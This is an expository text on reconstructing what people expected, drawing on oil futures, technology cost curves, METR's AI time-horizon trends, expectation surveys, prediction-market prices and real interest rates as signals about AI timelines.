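With 21 trading days, the error is 7.5σ² for the closing price and 7.5σ² + 6.5σ² = 14σ² for the monthly average. The ratio is 0.54, so using the closing price removes 46% of the error even though price changes are unpredictable. In the actual WTI data, it removed 39%. Re-estimating the vector autoregression on closing prices improved its one-month ratio to 0.73, which was still worse than the closing price's 0.61. Only futures beat the closing price by a statistically significant margin, and only at 12 and 24 months.

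Benyo, Ellwanger and Snudden (2025), in *A Reappraisal of Real-time Forecasts of the Real Price of Oil*, replicated Baumeister and Kilian's study and reached the same conclusion. Averaging several models helps somewhat. Garratt and colleagues gave equal weight to six forecasts, including the vector autoregression and the no-change forecast, and lowered the MSPE for Brent crude by 2.5% to 8% at horizons of up to two years. But they measured the reduction against the monthly average, which is the easier benchmark.

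For a researcher who wants to know what people expected, the benchmark problem is more serious than a loss of forecast accuracy. If the oil price jumps in the last week of a month, a researcher using a model based on monthly averages will attribute to people a forecast that ignores the latest price, which they could read in any newspaper. At short horizons, the latest price is a better proxy for what an informed person expects oil to cost than this model's forecast.

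A researcher can relax the assumption that nobody foresaw a break by adding scenarios. An ordinary forecast from a vector autoregression sets all future shocks to zero. Kilian shows how to add particular shocks, such as a loss of Libyan production or a global recovery, and weight the resulting forecasts by the probability of each scenario. As of December 2010, the ordinary forecast gave a 14% chance that oil would cost more than $100 a year later. With weights that favoured a global recovery, the chance was 40%. These weights were illustrative, and a researcher would need outside evidence of how likely people thought each scenario was, because otherwise the 40% reflects only the researcher's own judgement.

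### Technologies that get steadily cheaper

After inflation, oil costs about what it did in 1890, which helps explain why a forecast of no change is so hard to beat. Many technologies behave differently. A watt of solar panel capacity cost $256 in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) and $0.82 in 2013. A forecast of no change would have been badly wrong, and informed people presumably knew that costs were falling.

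Two formulas describe such declines. In its general form, Moore's law holds that cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

cost after t years = initial cost × e^(μt)

The rate μ is negative when the technology improves. If μ is −0.10, cost falls by about 10% a year. Gordon Moore's original observation was about the number of transistors on a chip, but researchers have since applied the same formula to many other products.

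Wright's law relates cost to experience, measured by the total number of units ever made:

cost = a × (cumulative production)^(−b)

Every doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, that factor is 0.80, so a product that costs $100 after 1,000 units costs $80 after 2,000 and $64 after 4,000. Economists call this an experience curve. To get a date from the curve, the forecaster also has to predict production.

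When cumulative production grows at a constant percentage rate, Wright's law is equivalent to Moore's law, because each doubling takes the same number of years. This makes the two hard to tell apart in practice. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two laws' errors across technologies and found that the errors usually had the same sign and a similar size. When one formula predicts too high a cost, the other probably does too, so agreement between them is weak evidence that either is right.

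### Error bands that widen with time

A single predicted cost says nothing about how confident an informed person should have been. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used past forecast errors to answer that question. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + random shock

The random-walk forecast starts from the latest cost and extends the average past change. Each year's cost builds on the last, so shocks from lucky or unlucky years carry into all later costs and accumulate. In the older approach, which fits a straight line to the logarithm of cost, a shock affects only one year. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially at short horizons.

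To test it, they collected cost histories for 66 technologies and kept the 53 that showed a statistically significant improvement. For each technology, they treated a past year as the present, estimated μ from the five most recent annual changes, and forecast every later year for which they had data. This procedure, called hindcasting, produced 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 were for no more than 20 years ahead.

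The model also implies how large the errors should be. With m past changes and a horizon of τ years, the expected squared error, in units of the variance of the annual shocks, is

(m − 1) / (m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from future shocks, one each year. The τ²/m term comes from misjudging the average rate of change. This error repeats every year, so it grows faster. The fraction in front allows for having to estimate the size of the shocks as well. Taking the square root gives the typical error as a multiple of one year's shock.

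| Years ahead | With 5 past changes | With 20 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.1 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 6.7 |

Once Farmer and Lafond had scaled the errors in this way, those for different technologies and horizons followed roughly the same distribution, so a forecaster with a short history for one technology can draw on data from the others. To get this fit, they had to assume that shocks tend to carry over into the following year, which widens the forecast bands. For solar panels, they put the chance that the 2030 price would be at or above the 2013 price at roughly 5%.

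DRAM, a type of computer memory, shows how wide the bands can be. In their data, DRAM's μ is −0.45, a fall of 36% a year, and the standard deviation of the annual shocks is 0.38. From a starting cost of $100, the central forecast is $64 after one year and $1.11 after ten. With 36 past changes to estimate from, and assuming that shocks don't carry over from one year to the next, a band of one standard deviation runs from $43 to $94 after one year and from $0.29 to $4.32 after ten. The ten-year error is a factor of 3.9 in either direction. Costs take about three years to fall by that much at DRAM's pace, so the date when DRAM reaches $1.11 is uncertain by about three years either way.

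The test is a flawed guide to past expectations because Farmer and Lafond selected the 53 technologies by looking at their whole histories. They dropped 13 others, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster in the 1960s didn't know which group nuclear power would end up in, so the bands may be too optimistic for a technology whose long-run improvement is still in doubt. Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies with faster improvement had larger shocks, so a steep trend isn't necessarily predictable.

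### Experts and models compared

Experts might know things about a technology that its cost history doesn't show. Farmer and Lafond mention a discouraging case in which forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (Meng, Way, Verdolini and colleagues, 2021) systematically compares experts' past forecasts for six energy technologies with forecasts generated from Moore's and Wright's laws as of various past years. It checks both against the costs observed in 2019.

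The models did better than the experts overall. Their ranges contained the observed cost much more often, and their median forecasts were closer to it. But both underestimated progress for almost every technology. Meng and colleagues suggest that policy and market forces had changed the energy sector, a kind of break that neither formula allows for.

Six technologies are a small sample, and their costs may have fallen for shared reasons. But the result shows the danger of using the model's forecast as a measure of what energy experts expected. A researcher who did so would have credited the experts with more accurate beliefs than they held and underestimated how much the 2019 costs surprised them.

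### Extrapolating AI progress

AI has no single cost series like that of solar panels, so forecasters extrapolate measures of what AI models can do. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, publishes one of the most widely used. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model, it then fits a curve relating the success rate to the time people needed. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

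If the horizon doubles at regular intervals, the time to reach a target is

log₂(target / current horizon) × doubling time

METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. A working month is about 167 hours, so the target is log₂(167/12) ≈ 3.8 doublings away. How long that takes depends on which past models the forecaster includes. The doubling times below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026).

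| Models included | Doubling time | Time from 12 to 167 hours | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 207 days | 26 months | April 2028 |
| From 2023 | 131 days | 16 months | June 2027 |
| From 2024 | 89 days | 11 months | January 2027 |

The inputs are not strictly comparable, because METR calculated these doubling times before it corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The correction affects the doubling time less than the choice of window does. If it lowered the last model's horizon in a two-year series by the full 20% and left the first model's unchanged, the 89-day doubling time would become about 93 days. Moving the start of the window from 2024 back to 2019 makes the doubling time more than twice as long.

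Neither window is obviously right. A long one averages over an older, slower pace, which misleads if progress has permanently sped up. A short one contains few models, so a couple of unusually good releases can change the slope, and the τ²/m term in Farmer and Lafond's formula becomes large. Starting in 2024 also involves some hindsight, since forecasters became interested in that window after seeing the horizon rise faster. A reconstruction of what informed people expected in early 2026 should report the whole range from 11 to 26 months, widened further for noise around each trend. A researcher who wants a single figure can look for evidence of which window people used at the time, or fix a rule before seeing how the forecasts turn out.

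The assumption that people knew the data is also doubtful for AI. A trend in published results describes, at best, what a well-read outsider would expect, because most of the public has never heard of a time horizon, and employees of AI companies may have tested models that the public won't see for months.

### Scores with a ceiling

Many AI tests report the percentage of questions answered correctly. Extending a rising score in a straight line soon gives a forecast above 100%. Suppose the best scores in three successive years are 50%, 73% and 88%. The average gain is 19 points a year, which puts next year's score at 107%.

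The usual remedy is to extrapolate the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

The three scores have log-odds of 0, 1.0 and 2.0. The next two values on the line are 3.0 and 4.0, which convert back to 95% and 98%. Equal steps in log-odds become smaller steps in percentage points as the score approaches 100%. The scale is symmetric around 50%, so it also suits tests on which models are just starting to score above zero.

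Log-odds don't help once a test saturates, meaning that the best models score too high for the test to distinguish between them. If 3% of the answers in a test's key are wrong, a perfect model scores about 97%. Log-odds then level off at about 3.5, which looks like the end of progress. At a score of 100%, log-odds are infinite and can't be extrapolated. Once a test saturates, forecasters have to move to a harder one, and to continue the old series they need scores from several models on both tests.

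A time horizon has no upper limit in principle, but the available tasks limit how long a horizon can be measured reliably. In May 2026, METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Because this lower bound is so close to the 12-hour starting point, it does little to show which doubling time is right. The 167-hour forecast is also well above the range METR can check with those tasks.

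A real break in the trend is hard to tell from saturation as it happens, because the measured line bends in both cases. Checking other tests where scores are still well below the maximum can help. Farmer and Lafond's error bands allow for breaks to the extent that the 53 technologies had them, but nobody has a comparable collection of completed AI trends for estimating how often AI trends break.

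### A trend is not a milestone

Even a perfect forecast of the time horizon would not give the date of a milestone such as "AI can do a month of a software engineer's work". Someone still has to decide what level of the measure counts as reaching it. A horizon of 167 hours means success on half of the month-long tasks in a test, but an employer may want success on nine in ten. The test tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which much real work lacks.

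The threshold can matter as much as the trend. Suppose two people accept the same data and trend, but one thinks a 167-hour horizon is sufficient and the other wants a full working year of 2,000 hours. Their thresholds are 3.6 doublings apart. At 89 days per doubling, the stricter threshold moves the expected date from 11 months away to 22. At 207 days per doubling, it moves the date from 26 months away to 50.

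Past data can't resolve this disagreement, because it is about how to interpret the milestone's wording. Forecasters can avoid part of the disagreement by predicting the measure itself, as some forecasting panels have done with time horizons. If the question is about the milestone, the researcher has to ask people which threshold they have in mind.

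## Asking people what they expect

In a survey, people state their beliefs directly, so the researcher doesn't have to infer them from prices or models. The researcher also chooses whom to ask, such as drivers, oil analysts or AI researchers. Respondents don't need to trade anything or know any economics.

Watching what people do is a poor substitute for asking them what they expect. A buyer who chooses a car with high fuel consumption may care little about running costs, or may expect gasoline to get cheaper. Manski points out that observed choices are often consistent with many combinations of preferences and expectations, so economists usually make assumptions about expectations in order to estimate preferences. Wrong assumptions distort those estimates. Suppose the price of gasoline rises by $1 and buyers expect 50 cents of the rise to last. A researcher who assumes they expect all of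 it to last will conclude that they care about fuel costs half as much as they actually do.

### Why ask for probabilities

Many surveys ask whether something is "likely" or whether prices will "go up". One respondent may call a 55% chance likely and another may reserve the word for 90%, so researchers can't compare their answers. Probabilities put everyone on the same scale. Researchers can also check them for consistency, for example by making sure that nobody gives inflation above 4% a higher chance than inflation above 2%.

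*Measuring and Interpreting Expectations of Equity Returns* (Dominitz and Manski, 2005) analysed answers to questions of this type from two US household surveys. Interviewers asked for the percent chance that an investment in a diversified mutual fund would gain value over the next year.

Asking about several ranges, or bins, gives a whole distribution. Suppose a forecaster answers a question about next year's inflation as follows.

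| Inflation | Probability | Midpoint | Midpoint × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 2% | 20% | 1 | 0.2 |
| 2% to 4% | 50% | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4% to 6% | 20% | 5 | 1.0 |
| 6% to 8% | 10% | 7 | 0.7 |

The mean is the sum of the last column, 3.4%. To get the spread, the researcher squares each midpoint's distance from the mean, weights the squares by the probabilities and adds them up:

0.2 × 2.4² + 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.2 × 1.6² + 0.1 × 3.6² = 3.04

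The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, or 1.7 percentage points. These figures assume that the probability in each bin sits at its midpoint. The mean would be 2.4% if the probability sat at the bottom of each bin and 4.4% if it sat at the top, so the answers alone locate the mean only to within the width of one bin.

The spread of one person's distribution differs from the disagreement between people. If one forecaster is certain of 2% inflation and another is certain of 6%, they disagree widely, but neither is uncertain. When a researcher averages several people's distributions with equal weights, the two add up:

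variance of the averaged distribution = average individual variance + variance of the individual means

A survey that collects only single numbers captures just the second part, the disagreement.

### What drivers expect of gasoline prices

The Michigan Survey of Consumers reaches about 500 Americans a month. Since 1993, interviewers have regularly asked them whether gasoline prices will go up, go down or stay about the same over the next five years, and then by how many cents a gallon. *What Do Consumers Believe About Future Gasoline Prices?* (Anderson, Kellogg and Sallee, 2011) uses the answers to test whether drivers expect the inflation-adjusted price to stay the same.

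They adjusted each person's answer for the inflation that person expected. If gasoline costs $2.00 and a driver expects it to rise by 40 cents over five years while other prices rise by 3.5% a year, the expected price in today's money is 2.40 / 1.035⁵ = $2.02, almost unchanged.

This calculation relies on drivers answering in dollars not adjusted for inflation. Interviewers told drivers to do this if they asked, but few people think about the distinction. A separate survey in October 2010 asked for inflation-adjusted prices, and consumers expected an increase about as large as the unadjusted one in the Michigan data. Anderson and colleagues therefore suspect that respondents ignored the instruction to adjust for inflation.

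Between 1993 and 2009, drivers expected the real price to rise by an average of 4.6 cents from an average of $2.04, an increase statistically indistinguishable from zero. Up to 2007, a $1 rise in the current price raised the expected price by $0.99 (95% confidence interval $0.91 to $1.07). These results support the no-change rule that Baumeister and Kilian used for consumers.

The rule failed in the financial crisis of 2008, when the price of gasoline fell by half and drivers expected a rebound. Within six months, prices had recovered about a third of the fall. A companion paper, *Forecasting Gasoline Prices Using Consumer Surveys* (Anderson, Kellogg and colleagues, 2011), found that drivers' forecasts were generally as accurate as the no-change forecast and much more accurate during the crisis, when they moved with futures prices.

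Drivers were much less accurate about local prices. When gasoline prices in one state rose relative to the rest of the country, only a quarter to a third of the difference remained after a year. Drivers expected 80% to 87% of it to last five years. Most of the price changes they see are national, and a driver who sees only local prices can't easily tell which ones are local.

Respondents' answers also varied widely around the average. The standard deviation was 62 cents in a typical month, so "consumers expect no change" describes the average but not most drivers.

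### What professionals expect of oil prices

Consensus Economics, a survey firm, polls about 180 specialists at banks, industrial companies and forecasting firms each month, and about two thirds of them answer the questions on oil. Everyone replies on a fixed day, and the firm publishes only the average. In *Modeling ex-ante risk premia in the oil market*, Prat and Uctum (2021) tested these averages over 1989–2019 with the efficiency regression described earlier, replacing the futures spread with the expected price change. Unbiased forecasts would again give a slope of 1.

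| Horizon | Slope | Standard error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.004 |
| 12 months | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

The experts' three-month forecasts of price changes had almost no value. When they expected a 10% rise, prices rose on average only 1.4 percentage points more than when they expected no change. This fits Alquist and Kilian's finding that the no-change forecast easily beat professional surveys.

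Prat and Uctum reject rationality at both horizons, but their evidence at 12 months is weaker than they suggest. The 12-month slope is only 1.7 standard errors below 1. When they allow for errors in measuring the expectation, it rises to 0.67, one standard error below 1. They also cite the correlation between errors in successive months, but even rational forecasters would make correlated errors, because 12-month forecasts made a month apart share eleven months of news.

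### The contest over inflation

Surveys have a much better record on inflation. In *Do Macro Variables, Asset Markets, or Surveys Forecast Inflation Better?* (2007), Andrew Ang, Geert Bekaert and Min Wei compared four ways of forecasting US inflation a year ahead:

- time-series models, which use only past inflation
- regressions based on the Phillips curve, the relationship between inflation and economic activity
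- models based on interest rates at different maturities
- surveys of households and professionals

NBER's *Do Macro Variables, Asset Markets, Or Surveys Forecast Inflation Better?* (2006) compared methods by how well they forecast inflation in years not used for their estimates. The surveys did best, and the interest rate models did relatively badly. Combining the surveys with the other methods added little. The professionals in the Survey of Professional Forecasters and the Livingston Survey, a long-running poll of economists, were the most accurate, but even the Michigan households beat the time-series models, the Phillips curve and the interest rate forecasts.

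Later work largely upheld the result for professionals. Faust and Wright (2013), in *Forecasting Inflation*, found that forecasts involving human judgement were very hard to beat. They traced much of the advantage to good estimates of current inflation and of its long-run level, and forecasts that followed a simple path between the two did almost as well. Professionals may therefore do well in surveys because they know where inflation is and where it tends to settle, without knowing much about the path between. Both households and professionals badly underestimated the inflation surge of 2021–22.

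The difference between oil and inflation makes sense because any news about oil that professionals have read is already in today's price, so a no-change forecast reflects it too. Inflation figures arrive late and contain temporary swings that an informed person can discount. A group's good record on one quantity is therefore weak evidence about its record on another.

Households and professionals also differ in what they pay attention to. The San Francisco Fed's *Consumer Vibe Check* finds a moderate relationship between households' expectations of gasoline prices and of overall inflation. Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Kumar (2018) surveyed company managers in New Zealand for *How Do Firms Form Their Expectations?*. Although managers set prices, their answers looked more like those of households than those of professionals. The managers disagreed widely, and on average they put inflation far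 too high.

### Slow averages and excitable individuals

A survey taken repeatedly also shows how beliefs respond to news. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, proposed a simple test:

outcome − average forecast = c + b × (average forecast now − average forecast last quarter) + error

Both forecasts are for the same future period. If forecasters use all available information, the revision can't predict the error, so b is 0. If b is positive, upward revisions tend to be too small, which means the average forecast moves too slowly.

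One explanation is that only some people update each quarter. Let λ be the share who keep their old forecast, and suppose the rest switch to the best available forecast. The average then covers a fraction 1 − λ of the distance to the best forecast and leaves a fraction λ as error. The slope is the ratio of the two:

b = λ / (1 − λ), so λ = b / (1 + b)

In the version published in 2015, Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimated a slope of about 1.2 for professional forecasts of US inflation, which gives λ = 1.2 / 2.2 = 0.55. With that slope, if the average forecast rises from 2.0% to 2.5%, inflation will on average turn out to be 3.1%. A λ of 0.55 means a forecaster has a 45% chance of updating each quarter, and so updates on average every 2.2 quarters, or six to seven months.

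At that rate, half of an error would disappear in about three and a half months. In *What Can Survey Forecasts Tell Us About Informational Rigidities?*, Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2008) had followed three surveys after particular economic shocks and found slower adjustment, with half of the average error remaining after six months to a year.

*Lumpy Forecasts* (Baley and Turén, 2024) documents that professional forecasters change their inflation forecasts infrequently and by large amounts, which it explains by a fixed cost of revising and strategic concerns. An answer collected in June may therefore be an opinion the forecaster formed in March.

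Bordalo, Gennaioli, Ma and Shleifer (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, ran the same regression on individual forecasters and usually found a negative slope, meaning that people who raised their forecasts tended to raise them too far. This result and the earlier one can both hold if forecasters see different evidence.

Suppose everyone expects inflation of 2%, and it will turn out to be 4%. Anna's evidence points to 8% and Ben's points to 0%. Each moves 40% of the way towards their own evidence, so Anna forecasts 4.4% and Ben forecasts 1.2%. Anna revised upwards and is too high, and Ben revised downwards and is too low, so both moved too far. But their average rose too little, from 2% to 2.8%, because the errors in their evidence cancel out in the average and each of them moved only 40% of the way towards that evidence.

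More generally, let w be the weight people give their own evidence and G the weight it deserves given how noisy it is. In this simple setting, the slopes are

average forecast: 1/w − 1

individual forecasts: G/w − 1

The average moves too slowly whenever w is below 1, and individuals overreact whenever w is above G. Suppose evidence deserves a weight of G = 0.25 and people give it w = 0.4. The slope is then 1.5 for the average and −0.375 for individuals, and λ is 0.6. If people had weighed the evidence correctly, λ would have been 0.75. λ therefore measures how slowly the average belief moves, and we can't use it to judge whether anyone reasoned well.

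A single slope may also combine periods in which forecasters made different errors. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* argues that forecasters' systematic errors change because the economy changes in ways nobody can foresee. If so, correcting today's survey by an error pattern estimated over past decades could make it less accurate.

### Whether people mean what they answer

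Respondents usually earn nothing for accuracy and may never act on their answers. Some answers are clearly careless. *What can we learn from the fifties?* finds that at least 65% of the "50 percent" answers to questions about equity returns in a US household survey convey no information. Dropping every 50 wouldn't remove all the uninformative answers, because at least 30% of them were other numbers.

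Careless answers can bias the survey average, particularly for unlikely events. If 80% of respondents give an event a 10% chance on average and the other 20% answer 50% without thinking, the survey average is 18%. The median is less affected.

Other evidence suggests that many answers reflect real beliefs. Among drivers interviewed twice, six months apart, Anderson and colleagues found that stable differences between people explained most of the disagreement. This is limited evidence, because with only two answers per person, fitting an average for each person would explain about half the variation even in random numbers.

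A better test compares people's answers with their choices. Armantier, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2015), in *Inflation Expectations and Behavior*, asked consumers for their inflation forecasts and then gave them investment decisions with real money at stake. Most chose in line with the inflation they had said they expected. Those who didn't tended to be less educated and less numerate. The link between stated expectations and choices is weaker outside the laboratory. Giglio, Maggiori, Stroebel and Utkus (2021), in *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios*, found that investors who expected higher returns held more stocks, but the effect was small on average and stronger among those who paid attention and traded often.

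So people's stated beliefs help predict their behaviour, though not reliably for an individual. The link is easier to check for decisions people make regularly than for events that few of them have reason to plan around.

### Measuring the risk premium directly

A researcher can calculate the risk premium in oil futures by subtracting the average price that survey respondents expect from the futures price. This doesn't require assuming that traders are rational, because the expected price comes from people's answers rather than from what oil later cost. Prat and Uctum calculated the premium this way for 3-month and 12-month contracts, using futures prices from the same days as the survey answers.

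They compared the results with the conventional measure, which uses the later oil price in place of the expected one and so mixes the premium with forecast errors. The correlation between the two measures was −0.06 at three months and −0.01 at twelve, and the conventional measure varied three to four times as much. Most of its variation therefore came from forecast errors, at least if the surveyed experts expected the same prices as the traders.

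As oil rose between 2002 and 2008, the surveyed experts raised their forecasts but kept expecting the price to fall back. According to the Hamilton-Wu model, however, traders expected higher prices during the 2003–2008 surge than the futures market showed, and the premium Prat and Uctum estimate for the period has the opposite sign to the model's. The survey results favour the view that people were slow to recognise a lasting change in the market.

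A survey doesn't settle the matter, because the people answering it may not be the people setting the price. If traders expect $80 and experts expect $75, subtracting one from the other gives an apparent risk premium of $5 even if nobody cares about risk. Prat and Uctum conclude that investors were willing to pay for risk in 65% of months at the three-month horizon. In some of those months, the measured premium may only reflect disagreement between experts and traders.

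The experts' forecasts during the surge were consistently too low, but a historian who wants to know why an oil company they advised put off drilling in 2005 needs the forecasts without any correction for bias.

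## What market prices can say about AI when no contract covers the milestone

The closest thing to a futures price for an AI milestone is the price of an event contract, which pays $1 if a specified event happens by a given date and nothing otherwise. People trade these contracts for money on exchanges such as Kalshi and Polymarket, and for play money on Manifold. Many readers treat the price as a probability, taking 20 cents to mean a 20% chance.

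Event contracts suit events that are near and easy to verify. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) mentions an active market on which week OpenAI would release GPT-5. The price began to rise on 3 August 2025, four days before the release. But a release date depends on a company's schedule and is weak evidence of what AI can do. A contract on "AI can do any office job" would need long resolution criteria and might take decades to settle.

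A researcher who finds a contract close to the milestone should record its resolution criteria along with the price, because traders are betting on those criteria, not on the contract's title. Volume (the amount traded over a period) and open interest (the number of contracts outstanding) help show whether enough people are trading to keep the price current.

Thin trading also makes a price easier to manipulate. In *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, Page and Clemen (2013) review mixed evidence on manipulation. Prices in several experiments withstood attempts to move them, but one study reported successful manipulation of an election market. Traders who can influence the outcome may also change it to win their bets. With AI contracts, these traders could include employees who help decide when a model comes out.

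### Why a price need not equal a probability

A market price can differ from traders' average belief even when trading is heavy and nobody is manipulating it. Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, showed this for traders who care only about expected profit and stake their whole budget. At a price of 20 cents, $100 buys 500 contracts. A seller must put up 80 cents per contract, so $100 covers only 125. The market therefore balances when there are four sellers for every buyer. If budgets are unrelated to beliefs, the price equals the share of traders who think the probability is higher than the price.

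This leaves the average belief quite uncertain. At a price of 20 cents, a fifth of the traders could put the chance just above 20% while the rest put it at zero, for an average of about 4%. Or a fifth could be certain of the event while the rest put the chance just below 20%, for an average of about 36%. In general, if the price is π, the average lies between π² and 2π − π².

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that people rarely bet everything they have. They considered traders with logarithmic utility, for whom each doubling of wealth halves the value of an extra dollar. Such a trader buys

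contracts = wealth × (belief − price) / (price × (1 − price))

and a negative result means selling. Because demand rises in a straight line with belief, the price equals the average belief when wealth and beliefs are unrelated. If wealthier traders hold different beliefs, the price is an average weighted by wealth.

The two models can give very different prices. Suppose four traders give a milestone a 1% chance, a fifth gives it 25%, and each has $100. The average belief is 5.8%, and with logarithmic utility the price is 5.8 cents. If they all stake everything, the price is 20 cents, because at that price the fifth trader can buy 500 contracts and the other four together can cover the sale of 500.

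Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that with moderate disagreement and ordinary caution about risk, the gap between the price and the average belief is usually about a percentage point. On the eve of the 2004 US presidential election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, while polls found that 62% of people thought he was more likely to win. Wolfers and Zitzewitz tried several attitudes to risk and several distributions of beliefs that fitted both numbers, and the average belief was always close to 55%.

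An AI milestone is a harder case than the Bush contract. The gap tends to be smallest when prices are near 50 cents, as the Bush price was. Wolfers and Zitzewitz warn that their result may fail when beliefs are very spread out, especially if traders split into two camps, as they may well do on AI. The result also assumes that the event affects traders' wealth only through their bets, which is plausible for most elections but not for AI that can do most jobs.

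### The cost of tied-up money

A long wait for the payout also distorts the price. If money can earn 4% a year elsewhere, $1 in ten years is worth 1 / 1.04¹⁰ = 68 cents today. A contract with a 50% chance of paying $1 in ten years is therefore worth 34 cents to a buyer. If the venue pays 4% interest on the money traders have staked, the buyer loses nothing by waiting and the contract is worth 50 cents.

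Dividing every long-dated price by 0.68 to correct it would be a mistake, though, because the seller's money is tied up too. Someone who thinks the chance is 50% will pay up to 34 cents for the contract. They will also pay at most 34 cents for the opposite side, so they won't sell the contract for less than 66 cents. Between those prices, they don't trade.

Page and Clemen modeled this effect. If the interest rate is 4% and the venue pays no interest, their model gives the following limits.

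| Years to settlement | Highest price a buyer with a 50% belief pays | Lowest price a seller with a 50% belief accepts | Range in which anyone trades | Beliefs that stay out at a price of 50 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 cents | 52 cents | 4 to 96 cents | 48% to 52% |
| 5 | 41 cents | 59 cents | 18 to 82 cents | 39% to 61% |
| 10 | 34 cents | 66 cents | 32 to 68 cents | 26% to 74% |

Even a trader who is certain that the event won't happen will pay at most 68 cents for $1 in ten years, so nobody sells the ten-year contract below 32 cents. If everyone thought the chance was 5%, there would be no trades. When the contract trades at 50 cents, only people who put the chance below 26% or above 74% are trading. The limits are less strict in practice, because the model assumes that traders hold their contracts to the end, but they can sell early.

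Page and Clemen show that, for most plausible distributions of beliefs, having to wait for a payout pushes prices towards 50 cents. They checked this against more than 500,000 transactions in 1,787 markets. Prices were reasonably well calibrated close to settlement but clearly biased for distant events, with unlikely events too expensive and likely events too cheap. Traders could profit from the bias only if they were unusually willing to wait, which helps explain why it persisted.

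If traders think a milestone is unlikely by 2040, the price will tend to overstate its chances, even though the simple discounting argument implies the opposite. Play money doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because a Manifold user who ties up points for ten years can't use them on other questions.

### When the milestone changes what a dollar is worth

As with oil futures, traders pay less for an event contract that pays out in good times. Leaving aside the cost of waiting,

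price / (1 − price) = probability / (1 − probability) × (value of a dollar if it happens / value of a dollar if it doesn't)

Suppose traders have logarithmic utility and believe the milestone has a 50% chance of happening. If it would double their wealth, a dollar would be worth half as much to them afterwards, so a contract paying $1 if the milestone happens would trade at 33 cents. If it would halve their wealth, perhaps because they would lose their jobs, a dollar would be worth twice as much and the contract would trade at 67 cents. In either case, the price would differ from the probability they believe by 17 percentage points.

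A researcher can try to estimate this effect for oil futures from hundreds of past contracts, but no such record exists for AI milestones. Even the direction of the effect depends on who is trading. An investor with a large stake in an AI company and a translator worried about their income would want to pay different prices for the same contract, even if they agreed on the probability.

In the extreme case, a contract that pays out if humans go extinct should trade close to zero whatever traders believe, because nobody would be left to spend the winnings.

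### The interest-rate argument

Long-term interest rates avoid some of these problems. The market for US government bonds is enormous, and investors hold the bonds for reasons unrelated to any AI contract. A standard formula relates the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) to what people expect of the future:

r = ρ + δ + γg − ½γ²σ²

Here ρ is impatience, δ is the annual chance of an event after which money no longer matters, g is the expected growth of consumption, and σ is the uncertainty about that growth. The remaining term, γ, measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or may not live to spend their savings, so interest rates have to be higher to persuade them to save. Uncertainty about growth lowers rates, because people save more as a precaution.

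With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and no risk, growth of 2% implies a real rate of 3%, and growth of 10% implies 11%. If γ is 2, the two rates are 5% and 21%.

In early 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this reasoning in *AGI and the EMH* to ask whether markets expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon. The EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, the claim that prices already reflect the available information. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) develops the theory behind their argument.

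1. Advanced AI would either greatly speed up economic growth or, if it had goals that conflicted with ours, might kill everyone.
2. Expecting either outcome makes people less willing to save, which raises long-term real interest rates.
3. Real interest rates over 30 to 50 years are low.
4. Investors as a group therefore don't expect such AI within that time.
5. Either the investors are right and advanced AI is a long way off, or the market is badly wrong.

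The fourth step is weaker than it looks if investors are unsure whether growth will jump. Suppose growth stays at 2% for ten years and then may jump to 10%, with ρ at 1% and γ at 1. A promise of $1 in thirty years is worth 41 cents today without the jump and 8 cents with it. If the jump has a 10% chance, the promise is worth 0.9 × 41 + 0.1 × 8 = 37 cents, an interest rate of 3.3%. The last column of the table replaces the jump with extinction at some point in the thirty years, after which the promise is worth nothing.

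| Chance of the event | 30-year real rate, boom | 30-year real rate, extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 4.7% | 5.3% |

A 10% chance of either event raises the rate by less than half a percentage point, which a researcher could hardly distinguish from the effects of government borrowing or an ageing population. A small chance of long stagnation could cancel that increase. Low rates are therefore evidence that investors do not confidently expect transformative AI, but investors could still assign it a probability that many people would find alarming.

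Critics have mostly attacked the second step. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". An extra dollar soon loses its value if growth mostly means more of the same goods, but a rich person may still have good uses for it if growth brings new goods that people badly want, such as cures for diseases. In that case people would still have reason to save for the future, and interest rates might not rise.

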